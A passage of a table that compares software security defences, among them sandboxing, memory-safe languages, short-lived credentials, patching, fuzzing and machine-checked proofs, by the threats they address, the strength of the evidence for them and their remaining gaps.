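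| Authenticated internal traffic | Forged messages between machines | Mostly expert judgement | Intruders who control a trusted sender |
| Media decoding in a sandbox | Memory errors in decoders | Mostly expert judgement, with indirect support from phones | Escapes; an unsafe link to the engine |
| Memory-safe languages | Buffer overflows and similar errors | Strong: measured fall in Android's flaws | Older C code; unsafe blocks; mistakes in logic |
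| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Spread from one machine to others | Strong for narrow access: would have hindered the Hugging Face intrusion | Servers that must read the weights; intruders who can renew credentials |
| Fast patching | Publicly known flaws | Moderate: measured attack times and a known kernel flaw used at OpenAI | Zero-days; missing fixes; forgotten copies of libraries |
| Fuzzing and AI bug searches | Crashes, memory errors and some logic errors | Strong for finding flaws, weak for preventing attacks | Flaws that neither method finds; slow fixes |
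| Machine-checked proofs | Crashes and memory errors in the code they cover | Strong within the stated limits; no data on attacks | Other entry points, concurrent programs and code outside the proof |
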